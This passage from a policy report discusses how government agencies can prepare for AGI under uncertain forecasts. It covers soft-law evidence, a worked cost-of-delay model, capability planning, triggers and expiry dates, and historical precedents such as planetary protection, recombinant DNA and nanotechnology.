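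Most of the evidence about conflicting AI rules concerns legislatures. American state lawmakers introduced about 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens of them, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. In September 2025, a House subcommittee held a hearing on whether a federal law should override this patchwork of state laws. R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review* presents such a law as a way to give innovators more clarity. Unlike state laws, guidance that an agency writes for its own staff does not bind companies directly. Twenty versions of it would be untidy but would not burden anyone in the way Thierer describes, though twenty sets of contract terms might.

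Narayanan and Kapoor prefer several regulators to one. They approve of the light but varied oversight of self-driving cars in the United States, where federal, state and local authorities collected evidence and set standards, and companies knew they could lose their licences. With several regulators, one regulator's mistake doesn't leave the whole field unprotected. But a year later they acknowledged that resilience depends on many decision-makers working well together, which the US federal government is not known for. They blame this on decades of added procedures and opportunities to block decisions.

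Agencies could avoid much of the conflict by sharing definitions, incident forms and test results, while keeping separate rules where their work differs. A hospital regulator and a space agency have good reason to disagree about how long a system may safely be offline, but not about what counts as a break-in. Vaintrob recommends something similar for purchasing, so that a product approved by one agency would not have to repeat the whole approval process at the next.

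The Sanders–Casar bill would give the job to a single Department of Artificial Intelligence. Such a department could pay for specialists, use one set of terms and deal with developers directly. But it could be weakened by a single bad appointment, and a large company could influence one department more easily than thirty. A specialist body makes the most sense for risks that belong to no particular field. It would still have to ask other agencies what happens when, for example, a model fails in a tax office.

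Many people would prefer elected politicians to make the rules about AGI, because such rules involve choices about liberty, wealth and risk that voters never asked NASA to make. Kapoor and Narayanan describe three features that make an intervention "extraordinary" and therefore harder to justify: it acts on harms that have not yet happened, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal democratic process. An agency would probably be doing all three if it tried on its own authority to stop companies from training large models, whereas telling its own staff to keep a person in charge of a spacecraft is only a precaution.

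Thierer is one of the leading critics of early regulation, but he also wants Congress to settle the matter before the states do. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025), he urged Congress "to act promptly" on a national framework.

If agencies leave the question to Congress, it may go unanswered. Marchant recalls taking part in discussions where some people insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. Fifteen years later, the United States still had no law specific to it. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan found no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the superintelligence debate support. While agencies wait, they will still have to buy, refuse or repair AI systems.

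Public trust does not clearly favour either Congress or the agencies. The Federation of American Scientists cites a February 2026 Pew Research Center report in which 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. The question was about the government as a whole, so the result applies to Congress as much as to the agencies.

### Do written principles change what people do?

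Perhaps the most uncomfortable objection is that people ignore documents about ethics. If they do, an agency that publishes principles for AGI has wasted its time and may also have misled the public into thinking that someone is in charge.

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for people who work with computers. The ACM describes its code as a basis for ethical decisions. The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professionals with at least five years' experience, and asked each to imagine joining a company as a lead developer.

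They then randomly assigned people to two groups. One group read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The other read that it rested on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. Everyone answered the same 11 questions about what they would do in difficult situations, mostly based on real dilemmas that programmers had posted online. Participants could choose between two actions or say they were unsure.

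The code made no statistically significant difference to any answer, among either students or professionals. In one scenario, a developer could take company data home on a personal hard drive or stay late at the office. Among professionals, 84 percent chose to stay at the office whether or not they had seen the code. The result held when the researchers counted only the students who had opened the code or spent at least 30 seconds on the page.

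McNamara and colleagues did find one difference among the students. Nineteen recognised that a scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software hid cars' true emissions during inspections. None of them said they would write such software, while students who didn't mention the scandal were more willing to. The researchers suggest that well-known cases may teach ethics better than codes do. That is plausible, but they did not randomly assign students to follow the news, and students who follow it may differ in other ways.

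The experiment measured what people said they would do, and they may act differently at work. With only about 50 professionals in each group, it would probably have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The comparison group had also just read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested only what a detailed code adds to a general statement. Of the earlier studies of other professions that McNamara and colleagues cite, six found fewer unethical decisions where a code was present and two found no significant effect.

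This is good evidence that agencies can't expect much from a document that staff read once. But nobody in the experiment had a manager who asked about the code, a review that their project could fail or a contract to lose. NASA's framework resembles the ACM code if it is only posted on a website. It would work quite differently if NASA put the framework's questions into every project review, as McLarney and colleagues proposed, and the experiment cannot show whether that would succeed.

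*How soft law is used in AI governance*, by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant for Brookings, describes a database of 634 AI soft law programmes published between 2001 and 2019, about 90 percent of them in the last three years of that period. The public sector created 36 percent. Only about 30 percent of the programmes publicly mentioned any way of enforcing or implementing their provisions.

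That share is low, especially since the researchers counted quite mild measures. *Soft law 2.0*, another account of the project, lists staff training, a budget, a committee and a senior person who champions the cause, as well as stronger measures such as checks by an outside body. More than half of the programmes were recommendations or strategies, and another quarter were principles. Only 16 were certification or voluntary programmes. The project team warns that programmes without incentives may never be put into practice, or may serve mainly to make an organisation look ethical.

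The survey shows that governments were already writing a great deal of AI soft law, and that most AI soft law gave the public no way to tell how anyone would apply it. It does not measure whether anyone behaved better. Some programmes may have had mechanisms they never published, and others may have advertised committees that never met. The 30 percent covers companies and charities as well as governments, so we can't use it to compare agencies with the rest. The survey also ends before NASA wrote its framework.

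Newer programmes have the same weakness. The Federation of American Scientists notes that companies that depart from the voluntary risk assessments under Executive Order 14409 face bad publicity but no legal penalty. Publicity can work, as it did when OpenAI began to report incidents faster after the Australian scandal, but only if the public finds out.

Marchant's best example of effective soft law is stem-cell research. Leading journals will not publish a study unless the scientists show that they followed agreed standards, and scientists need to publish. He also notes that insurers can refuse to cover a company that ignores accepted guidelines, and that courts can hold it liable. AI is a harder case, because companies would have to give up profit to follow some guidelines.

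Agencies can use some incentives of the same kind. A research funder can make a standard a condition of a grant, and NASA can refuse to approve a project. But a reviewer has to be able to tell whether someone has complied. A reviewer can find out whether a program is able to start copies of itself, but it is much harder to tell whether an engineer has treated the program with respect.

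## How can an agency choose when forecasts disagree?

An agency can't settle when AGI will arrive, but it can often decide whether to start a particular piece of work without settling it. The choice depends on four quantities:

- the lead time for the work
- the chance each year that the capability the agency is worried about arrives
- the loss if it arrives while the agency is unready
- the cost wasted if the agency starts early and the work turns out to be wrong

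An agency could estimate all four quantities for a capability short of AGI. For example, a benefits office might worry about an AI agent that can invent a claimant, forge the documents and answer follow-up questions.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an agency needs four years to prepare and can start now or in two years. It will be unready for four years if it starts now and for six if it waits. If the chance of AGI arriving in any given year is p, the chance that it arrives within n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Being unready when AGI arrives would cause a loss of 100 units, and being ready would avoid the whole loss. Waiting therefore increases the expected loss by 100 times the added chance that AGI arrives before the agency is ready.

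| Yearly chance of arrival | Risk of being unready if work starts now | Risk if work starts in two years | Expected cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.8% | 11.4% | 3.7 |
| 5% | 18.5% | 26.5% | 7.9 |
| 10% | 34.4% | 46.9% | 12.5 |
| 50% | 93.8% | 98.4% | 4.7 |

Now suppose the preparation is a detailed rulebook that costs 20 units and has a 40 percent chance of being wrong, perhaps because it describes the wrong kind of system. If the agency could learn how to avoid the mistake by waiting two years, waiting would save 40 percent of 20, or 8 units. Delay costs 12.5 units if the yearly chance is 10 percent, so the agency should start now, but only 3.7 units if the yearly chance is 2 percent, so it should wait. Starting and waiting break even at a yearly chance of about 5 percent.

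A yearly chance of 5 percent gives even odds of arrival within about 13 and a half years, or by 2040. An official who trusts the forecasts centred on the mid-2030s should therefore start the rulebook, and one who trusts the surveyed researchers' median of 2047 (about 3 percent a year) should wait. But both can agree to start a training programme now. It costs 2 units and has the same 40 percent chance of being wasted, so it puts only 0.8 units at risk. It is worth starting whether the yearly chance of arrival is 2 or 10 percent, even if training would prevent just a quarter of the loss.

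Delay matters less at 50 percent a year (the bottom row of the table) than at 10 percent, because the capability will probably arrive before a four-year programme ends, whenever the programme begins. Above about 41 percent a year, the agency should not begin the rulebook and should look for something it can finish sooner. Sarma and colleagues similarly write that if the forecasts of AGI within one to four years are correct, much institutional preparation "would need to be radically compressed" or may come too late.

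Preparing faster also helps when the annual chance is moderate. At 10 percent a year, an agency that cut its lead time from four years to two would lower its risk from 34.4 to 19 percent, a bigger gain than from starting two years earlier. It might shorten its lead time by agreeing terms with outside specialists before it needs them, or by asking its lawyers now which powers it lacks.

### What the example leaves out

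Waiting could save more or less than 8 units. If two more years revealed only half of the likely mistakes in the rulebook, waiting would save 4 units, and the decision at 2 percent a year would be almost even. But a wrong rulebook can do more harm than the money spent on it, since other people have to follow it. If this doubled the loss from a mistake, waiting would save 16 units. The loss from delay is never more than about 15 units in this example, so the agency should then wait whatever the forecast.

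The estimate of the loss is even easier to get wrong. An official who put the loss at 1,000 units instead of 100 would lower the break-even from 5 percent a year to about 0.4 percent. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can justify almost any spending on precaution by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe. Like supporters of permissionless innovation, they note that the harm from bad rules is easy to overlook.

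In the example, the capability also has the same chance of arriving every year, and the agency gets no warning. In practice, an agency may see a capability coming. If it can count on a year's notice, it can safely postpone work that takes six months, but not work that takes four years.

Waiting could do more harm than the example allows if AI systems are closely connected to one another and to the rest of society. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that the harms of delay can then multiply, while the burdens of early action, such as extra safeguards, often just add up. It adds that the evidence may come too late, as in the Collingridge dilemma. The argument is plausible for a fault that spreads through a payment network, but much less so for a chatbot that gives bad advice in one office, because the office can switch it off.

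### When to use the technology

The value of waiting looks different when an agency is deciding whether to use AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents an economic model of how fast a society should adopt a technology that raises growth but might turn out to have disastrous uses. Each sector can keep the old technology or switch to the new one. If the disaster happens, some of the sectors that switched can't go back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become.

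Society doesn't know at the start whether a disaster is coming, but it becomes more optimistic each year without one. A sector should switch when the gain from switching now exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the probability society currently assigns to a disaster coming, multiplied by the yearly rate at which it would arrive, the chance of being unable to switch back, and the lasting loss that would follow.

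Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20 percent initial chance that a disaster is coming, an expected wait of 20 years if one is (a 5 percent chance each year), and a 50 percent chance that a sector is stuck. These three factors multiply to only 0.5 percent a year. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is coming falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent. Even so, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years at 3.8 percent.

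Faster growth from a technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly, but only when the damage in a sector would exceed what the technology produces there. Faster growth makes the possible damage grow faster too, and a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. When the damage is small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

The size of the effect depends a lot on the discount rate, which is how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed. Acemoglu and Lensman use 4 percent, barely above the faster growth rate. At that discount rate, a permanent loss that starts at one unit a year and grows with the technology equals a loss of 500 units today, compared with 71 at the slower growth rate. With a discount rate of 6 percent, the 500 would shrink to about 45. The general case for gradual adoption is therefore more convincing than the figure of 60 years,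 and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the values are.

They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learn by using it, an agency has a reason to try it on a small scale. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, supports this. In the model, greater uncertainty about how good AI will become can raise the value of a pilot, because a company can drop the pilot if AI disappoints and expand it if AI does well. It doesn't change the value of committing to AI immediately, which depends only on the average outcome.

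An agency can still prepare quickly, because Acemoglu and Lensman's argument is about commitments that are hard to undo. Training staff isn't one of them, but dismissing the people who know how to process claims by hand may be. In the model, companies adopt too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. A benefits office can have the same incentive if automation saves it money while claimants suffer from the mistakes.

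An agency could easily copy one of the policies in the model, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox. Sectors where little can go wrong may use the technology freely, and the most dangerous ones must wait until a set time. An office could let staff summarise letters with AI today but not use it in decisions to stop someone's payments until the office had more experience with it.

### No-regret measures

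Narayanan and Kapoor are not alone in favouring no-regret measures. In September 2025 about 80 people from government, industry, universities and civil society met in the US Capitol to discuss such measures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises the meeting and lists six options, which individual participants did not necessarily endorse:

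- definitions of advanced AI based on what it can do, with signposts that show when it is getting close
- government capacity to test AI independently
- war games and contingency plans
- regular exchange of information with frontier developers, including reports of incidents
- a central office to coordinate work on advanced AI risk, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center
- closer coordination with allies

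Most of these measures would be useful even without AGI. An agency that buys AI needs to test it anyway, and Services Australia would have benefited from an agreed way for OpenAI to report a break-in. War games give officials practice before a crisis, as participants pointed out. The central office is harder to call no-regret because it would need permanent staff and access to intelligence, and it might have little to do if progress slowed.

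A "no-regret" expense is one the agency could still defend if AGI never came. It could defend a course on investigating computer intrusions, but not one on negotiating with a superintelligence. The term can't mean that nothing is wasted, because even the training programme in the worked example loses 0.8 units on average.

Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish investments that hold up in any scenario, such as technical expertise, from policies that make sense only on a particular timeline. They put strict near-term safety requirements and a wait-and-see approach to jobs in the second group. Waiting also relies on a forecast. For example, a labour ministry can wait for job losses before it pays for retraining, but creating the programmes takes years of legislative and administrative work. If the ministry waited to create them and AI replaced many office workers quickly, it could not help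 those workers in time.

### Planning from capabilities

Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for the worst ones. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) argues that this works badly when nobody knows the likelihoods. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a disease that people could spread without symptoms. The UK's national security assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. A department that relies on that assessment and needs four years to prepare would start at least two years too late.

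Their alternative is to ask what capabilities a government would need in many different crises. "Capabilities" here means the government's own, not an AI system's. The method has three steps.

1. **Build a set of scenarios.** The team chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biological and in cyber attacks. Within each kind, they varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, which gives eight combinations.
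2. **Rate each capability in each scenario.** A capability pairs an action with a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. Raters decide whether the scenario calls for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from one to three.
3. **Apply a decision rule.** A cautious government might want only capabilities without harmful side effects. Another might care most about the worst scenarios.

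The question about improvisation is about lead time, because a government has to build beforehand whatever it can't put together during the crisis.

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on 13 of 65 capabilities. They judged that a government would have to prepare nearly all of the 13 in advance, and that some loss-of-control scenarios would require 12 of them at once. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. But under a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, and containing a model in use in 32 percent.

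If the rankings stayed similar in a larger study, officials could agree on what to build without agreeing on how much risk to accept. But the team members did the ratings themselves, with at most two ratings for each capability, and they describe the results as tentative. They also chose the more severe scenario when several fitted. Their "no-regret" decision rule counts how many crises a capability would help in. Every scenario includes a crisis, so the rule can't show that the money would be well spent if no crisis happened.

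A single agency could use the method on a much smaller scale. A tax authority might consider three scenarios: an AI agent files thousands of false returns, a supplier withdraws the model that answers taxpayers' questions, and an intruder changes bank details. For each one, staff would write down who would notice, who could order a system to stop, and how long it would take to return to manual work. If nobody could order a stop in any of the three, the authority should fix that first, whichever scenario is most likely. Mengesha and colleagues similarly recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis, which costs little.

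### An adaptive framework for public institutions

Capability planning helps an agency decide what to build, but not how to manage AI from month to month. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes a six-layer framework for ministries, courts, regulators and other large public bodies. The framework should remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues at its present rate or speeds up. The examples in the table show how a benefits office might apply it.

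| Layer | Example |
|---|---|
| Capability intelligence | Track what AI agents can do without help, and how reliably they handle the office's own cases |
| Risk tiering | Treat stopping a payment as more serious than misfiling a letter, because it is harder to put right |
| Conditional controls | Agree in advance how many wrongful refusals will suspend the system |
| Defence in depth | Combine restricted access, activity logs, human review and outside tests, since any one of them can fail |
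| Sociotechnical implementation | Decide who can overrule the system, and retrain staff, before it goes into use |
| Learning and revision | Review incidents, near misses and model updates every three or six months |

Xavier wants the conditional controls to take effect automatically, so that officials wouldn't have to argue during an emergency about whether to act. But somebody still has to choose the number of wrongful refusals, which the framework doesn't specify.

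Much of this is ordinary good administration, so it is easy to defend under any forecast. But Xavier has not tested the framework, and there is no estimate of its cost. In an office with two AI specialists, preparing quarterly reviews could take most of their time. The office would also need a complete list of its AI systems before it could sort them by risk, and NASA took two years to compile its first list. A small agency would probably do best to start with the list, then apply the other layers only to the few systems that could seriously hurt someone.

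### Triggers and how they fail

A trigger is an observable event, agreed in advance, that sets off a planned response. People with different forecasts can agree on such a plan because someone who thinks an event is decades away loses little by promising to act if it happens. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider long timelines if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

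Most agencies would find the second of these hard to use, because the evidence is inside the companies. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders who infer it from indirect signs would be far less reliable. An agency should prefer something it can check itself, such as how many of its own test cases an AI agent completes correctly.

A trigger also has to leave enough time to act. If an agency needs four years to prepare and the trigger occurs one year before the harm begins, the agency will be unready for the first three years of harm. So it should start slow work, such as obtaining legal powers, without waiting for the trigger, and delay only what it can do quickly.

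Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes several other ways that triggers fail. False alarms make people stop taking triggers seriously and press for weaker standards. If the threshold is too high, harm builds up before anyone responds. Adjusting the threshold to reduce one of these problems usually makes the other worse. An agency can limit the damage by matching its response to the quality of the evidence, so that a doubtful signal leads to a meeting and only a clear one shuts down a service.

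Someone also has to maintain the indicators by collecting data and replacing tests that have become too easy. Mengesha warns that without money for this, monitoring turns into an occasional check that gives no early warning. This is likely to happen in an agency where nothing has gone wrong for several years.

Uncertainty about the threshold can also discourage cooperation. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which group members must together contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. When they don't know where the danger point is, contributions collapse, even among people who want to cooperate, because each person doubts that the others will contribute enough. Agencies that rely on one another could face the same problem if they can't agree on when an AI system has become dangerous.

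Mengesha proposes a public registry in which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would file their plans in advance. Each plan would state the threshold for acting, the action and the resources set aside for it, so that others could see gaps and overlaps. Participants might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. The proposal is untested, and companies may resist it because a written commitment would make it harder to change their plans. But two agencies could exchange plans without a national registry, and they would at least find out if each was relying on the other to act first.

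### Expiry dates and how they fail

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares AI governance with the certification of aircraft software, argues that a governance document should state the conditions under which it remains valid. Most AI governance documents don't, so people treat them as valid indefinitely. The aviation standard DO-330 specifies which changes to a software tool require new approval, and the applicant has to prove that a change is harmless.

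The American National Planning Scenarios show what can happen without such conditions. The government wrote 15 scenarios in the mid-2000s, 12 of them about terrorism. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the scenarios kept shaping the official list of emergency capabilities long after the threats had changed.

A review date alone may not be enough. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) found that AI providers promise between zero and six months' notice before they withdraw a generally available model, and they don't always keep to it. Mistral gave three months' notice for one model instead of six. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down a version of GPT-4.1 three months later. An agency that audits its AI once a year could therefore be relying on the audit of a model its supplier no longer runs. It should set a date and also require a new review whenever the supplier replaces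 the model or gives it new powers, such as permission to send payments.

Expiry dates can also fail because busy officials renew a document without reading it, or miss the date and leave staff with no rules. If a permission to use an AI tool lapses by accident, staff lose the tool until someone renews it. But if a rule that a person must check every refusal lapses, claimants lose a protection and may not find out. Permissions should therefore end automatically, while safeguards should stay in force until someone decides to change them.

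## What do earlier technologies show about norms set in advance?

Most of the advice about triggers, expiry dates and no-regret measures comes from reasoning and models. It can also be checked against history, because governments and scientists have several times set norms for a technology that was new or did not yet exist. Five of these attempts had very different results: the precautions against carrying microbes between planets, the first guidelines on genetic engineering, a US study of molecular machines, the treaty on deep-sea mining, and a US law that postpones safety rules for people on private spacecraft. Because these cases were chosen for their differences, they can't show how often such norms succeed, but they help explain why one norm lasted and another stalled.

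### Planetary protection

In 1956, a year before the first satellite launch, the International Astronautical Federation was trying to coordinate work on keeping planets free of contamination, according to the National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018). Scientists feared that microbes from Earth might spread on Mars and make it impossible to study any life that had begun there, and that material brought back from space might harm life on Earth. Nobody knew whether Mars had life or whether bacteria from Earth could survive the trip.

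Some scientists thought the danger to Earth was overblown. In a 1960 letter, the biologist Norman Horowitz weighed it against the "potential benefits to mankind of unhampered traffic with the planets". Joshua Lederberg and Carl Sagan wanted strict precautions against contaminating either Earth or other planets, and they won the argument.

The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), which scientific organisations founded in 1958, maintains the international standard but has no spacecraft. NASA adopted its own policies for the Moon, Mars and Venus in 1963, the same year it borrowed its first planetary quarantine officer from the US Public Health Service. In 1964 COSPAR set interim limits, such as a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 that a lander would carry a single living organism.

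Three years later, the Outer Space Treaty made the general aim a legal duty. Article IX requires countries exploring other worlds to "avoid their harmful contamination", a term the treaty does not define. Article VI makes governments responsible for private missions too. COSPAR's detailed guidance is voluntary, so scientists have been able to change it without reopening the treaty.

| Year | Change to COSPAR's guidance |
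|---|---|
| 1969 | Limits the chance of contaminating a planet while scientists are still exploring it for life |
| 1984 | Replaces that calculation with categories based on destination and type of mission |
| 1994 | Refines the guidance for Mars |
| 2002 | Adds the outer planets, icy moons and the return of samples |
| 2008 | Adds guidelines for people on Mars |
| 2026 | Adds rules for icy worlds in general |

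Some changes loosened the rules. After scientists studied samples from the Moon and found them harmless, NASA and COSPAR stopped requiring special containment for them. In the 1990s they stopped requiring the strictest sterilisation for every Mars lander. By 2017 an ordinary lander could carry up to 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces, but one that looked for living organisms could carry no more than 30 unless the parts that handled samples were sterilised.

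The process has also produced mistakes. In 2000 a committee of the National Academies recommended going back to probability calculations for Jupiter's moon Europa, with two members dissenting, and NASA and COSPAR agreed. When NASA asked for another review in 2011, the new committee quickly concluded that the method was not scientifically defensible. The old test for icy worlds was the presence of liquid water, but COSPAR (2026) points out that some brines stay liquid below −40°C and are still uninhabitable. The 2026 version uses temperature as its main test instead, since no known organism from Earth can reproduce below −28°C.

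The National Academies found no serious disputes between countries over what the treaty requires or whether anyone has complied, and every spacefaring nation has said it will follow COSPAR's guidance. NASA also requires foreign space agencies to follow the guidance when they use its equipment. This is a good record for a voluntary standard. But the Academies also list conditions that made it easier to achieve: few countries flew such missions, the United States led them, the missions after Apollo carried no people, the aim was narrow, and no private company was flying to places where contamination was a concern.

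Few of these conditions hold for AI. A small number of companies build the most capable models, but they are private, they compete, and people want norms on many issues, from cyberattacks to jobs. NASA was also building spacecraft itself when it did most of the work on planetary protection, and its policies supplied nearly all the substance of COSPAR's guidelines. The closest AI equivalent would be OpenAI writing a safety standard that other developers then adopted. With AGI, NASA would be writing norms for machines that other people build, so its experience with planetary protection is less relevant than McLarney and colleagues implied.

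The norm may now face its hardest test in crewed missions to Mars, because people carry far more microbes than a clean robot does. In 2018 the United States had not settled which agency could regulate a private mission there. Benardini, Lalime and colleagues (2026) report in *NASA Office of Planetary Protection Update and Status* that NASA has since cancelled its interim directive on human missions to Mars. It is developing a new approach alongside its plans for the missions, which are its top priority. Its requirements for robotic missions were due to expire on September 24, 2026, two months after the agency paused most updates to its directives. COSPAR insists that countries should not relax planetary protection goals to accommodate a crew, but it can't compel them to comply.

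### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to the DNA of another. They didn't know whether a harmless gut bacterium that received a gene from a virus might cause disease, and they could hardly find out without doing some of the experiments. This was an early form of the Collingridge dilemma.

Scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 and recommended that recombinant DNA research continue with precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had set up an advisory committee the previous October. The committee met right after the conference and started from its recommendations. In 1976 NIH issued guidelines that required laboratories to contain experiments according to their estimated risk and temporarily barred scientists from releasing any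 organism containing recombinant DNA into the environment.

NIH was partly a developer, since it had its own laboratories and paid for much of the work elsewhere. University scientists who ignored its guidelines risked losing their funding. Scientists funded by other sources did not have to comply at first. Other federal agencies later adopted the guidelines. Congress considered extending them to private industry but never did, though some states and cities made their own rules and many companies voluntarily sent NIH their plans for approval.

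The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research were much harder to change than to issue. The 1976 version had no clear procedure for timely revision, so a scientist who suggested a change could seem to be asking for permission to break the rules. The struggle to revise them lasted until December 1978.

Under the new version, the advisory committee discussed each proposed change and any public comments in an open meeting, and the director made the final decision. NIH also added 14 members to the committee, six of whom were not biologists, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). After that, NIH revised the guidelines about every three months. In January 1980 it lowered the containment requirements for some experiments with a laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that scientists used in about 80 percent of all studies. Other industrialised countries relaxed their rules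 around the same time.

NIH's early containment rules probably delayed the research by two or three years at most. Their strictness was reasonable in 1976, because NIH could not have known that the feared diseases would not appear, and it could loosen containment later far more easily than it could recall an escaped organism. The avoidable mistake was leaving out a way to change the rules. An agency can avoid this in any AI norm by stating in the first version who may propose a change, who decides and how long the decision should take.

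*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) takes this history as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves, although more recent events, such as the 2014 incidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, suggest the opposite. The scientists did act early and voluntarily, but they also faced outside pressure. A funder wrote the guidelines, and some members of Congress seemed ready to create a new regulatory agency.

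NIH's power comes mainly from its ability to withhold grants. Frontier AI developers mostly pay for their own research, so no agency has that power over them. The US National Science Foundation could attach conditions like NIH's to grants for university research on topics such as programs that copy themselves. This would be worth doing, but it would not affect the largest models.

### Molecular nanotechnology

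Nanotechnology is the closest parallel to AGI, because Congress asked an expert body to investigate a capability that nobody had and many people thought impossible. K. Eric Drexler and others had proposed molecular manufacturing, in which computer-controlled machines too small to see would build products molecule by molecule. Some of those machines might also copy themselves.

In April 2000, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine that intelligent, molecular-scale robots that could replicate threatened to make humans an endangered species. According to the record of a 2003 hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives, his warning started a debate, but many experts dismissed it as science fiction. Almost two decades later, NASA's team expected the same reaction to its appendix on AGI.

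Congress responded in December 2003 by passing the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, which placed no limits on molecular machines. The act required two one-time studies from the National Research Council. The council, which then carried out such studies for the National Academies, doesn't build technology and has no power to regulate it. One study was to determine whether molecular self-assembly was a technically feasible way to make materials and devices. The other was to assess whether the country needed standards, guidelines or strategies for responsible development, including for self-replicating machines, their release into nature, and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI.

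The act also requires the federal nanotechnology programme to consider ethical and social concerns while the technology is still in development, including the use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". It suggests citizens' panels and other public discussions to gather views from outside government. The act authorised money for NASA, from $34.1 million in 2005 to $42.3 million in 2008, so NASA belonged to a programme with a legal duty to consider superhuman AI more than 17 years before the agency published its framework. That duty covers only AI that nanotechnology helps to create, and it was still in the text after Congress last amended the act in 2022.

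#### A change of wording

Congress originally planned to ask about molecular manufacturing, but late in the process it changed the term to "molecular self-assembly", which is quite different. In self-assembly, molecules drift in a liquid and join when their shapes and charges match, without a machine to place them. Ice crystals form by a similar process.

Supporters of molecular manufacturing were unhappy with the change. In interviews Rawstern published in *Self-Assembly*, Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute argued that self-assembly was so obviously feasible that nobody needed to study it. Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology blamed the change on lobbying by the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, which he thought wanted to turn attention away from the more powerful technology. Both wanted the government to take molecular manufacturing seriously, so Phoenix's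 account of the motive warrants some caution. But Peterson was right that the new wording made the question easier.

An agency that commissions a study of AGI could run into the same problem. For example, if a company persuaded the agency to ask whether "advanced AI" is useful for office work, the answer would be yes, and the agency would learn nothing about systems that can copy themselves.

#### What the council found

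The committee held a workshop in February 2005 and published its findings in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006). It quickly answered the literal question by finding that self-assembly was feasible for making both materials and simple devices. Manufacturers already used it to make materials such as membranes and simple devices such as sensors for medical tests.

The committee then considered the harder question of whether manufacturing systems could build complex objects with molecular precision. Self-assembly alone would not be enough, because it has no way to correct errors. If one joint in 1,000 goes wrong, a structure with 100 joints would come out right about 90 percent of the time, but one with 10,000 joints would do so only about once in 22,000 attempts. Factories and living cells avoid this problem by sorting and purifying parts between stages.

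The kind of machine Drexler proposed would need a very low error rate, great speed and almost perfect energy efficiency to make large objects. Supporters had published technical arguments that this was attainable. The committee saw a "gulf" between laboratory results and the popular image of molecular machines that cheaply make computers or buildings, but it did not call the idea impossible. Feasibility would depend on how efficient the process could become.

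The committee also calculated that if the smallest features chip factories could make kept halving in size every five years or so, industry would be working at the scale of single atoms in about 40 years. It immediately warned that nobody could predict the actual course, partly because silicon transistors would stop working before they got that small. The same caution applies to extending METR's chart of AI time horizons, since a trend can end for reasons the chart doesn't show.

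The government never regulated molecular machines as a separate technology, and nobody has built the kind of factory Drexler described. The act authorised spending only up to 2008, and several later bills to renew it failed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*.

In terms of the worked example in the previous section, the study put very little at risk. A licensing system for self-replicating machines would have cost much more, and officials would have had nothing to license. Congress had reason to ask, since nobody in 2003 could be sure the machines were far away. The committee gave officials a much better idea of what stood between existing experiments and the feared capability.

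The committee's approach is worth copying because it broke a vague idea into error rate, speed and efficiency, which engineers can measure. An agency could do the same with AGI by measuring how often an AI agent finishes a long job without help, or how often staff have to correct the result.

The parallel between molecular manufacturing and AI is weaker on timing, because molecular manufacturing had no working prototype in 2003, whereas people already use AI models that outperform experts at some tasks. A one-time study suited molecular manufacturing because the field changed little from year to year. A similar study of AI that began in early 2025 and appeared in 2026 would have missed several generations of models, so an agency would need a short assessment that it can repeat.

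### Deep-sea mining

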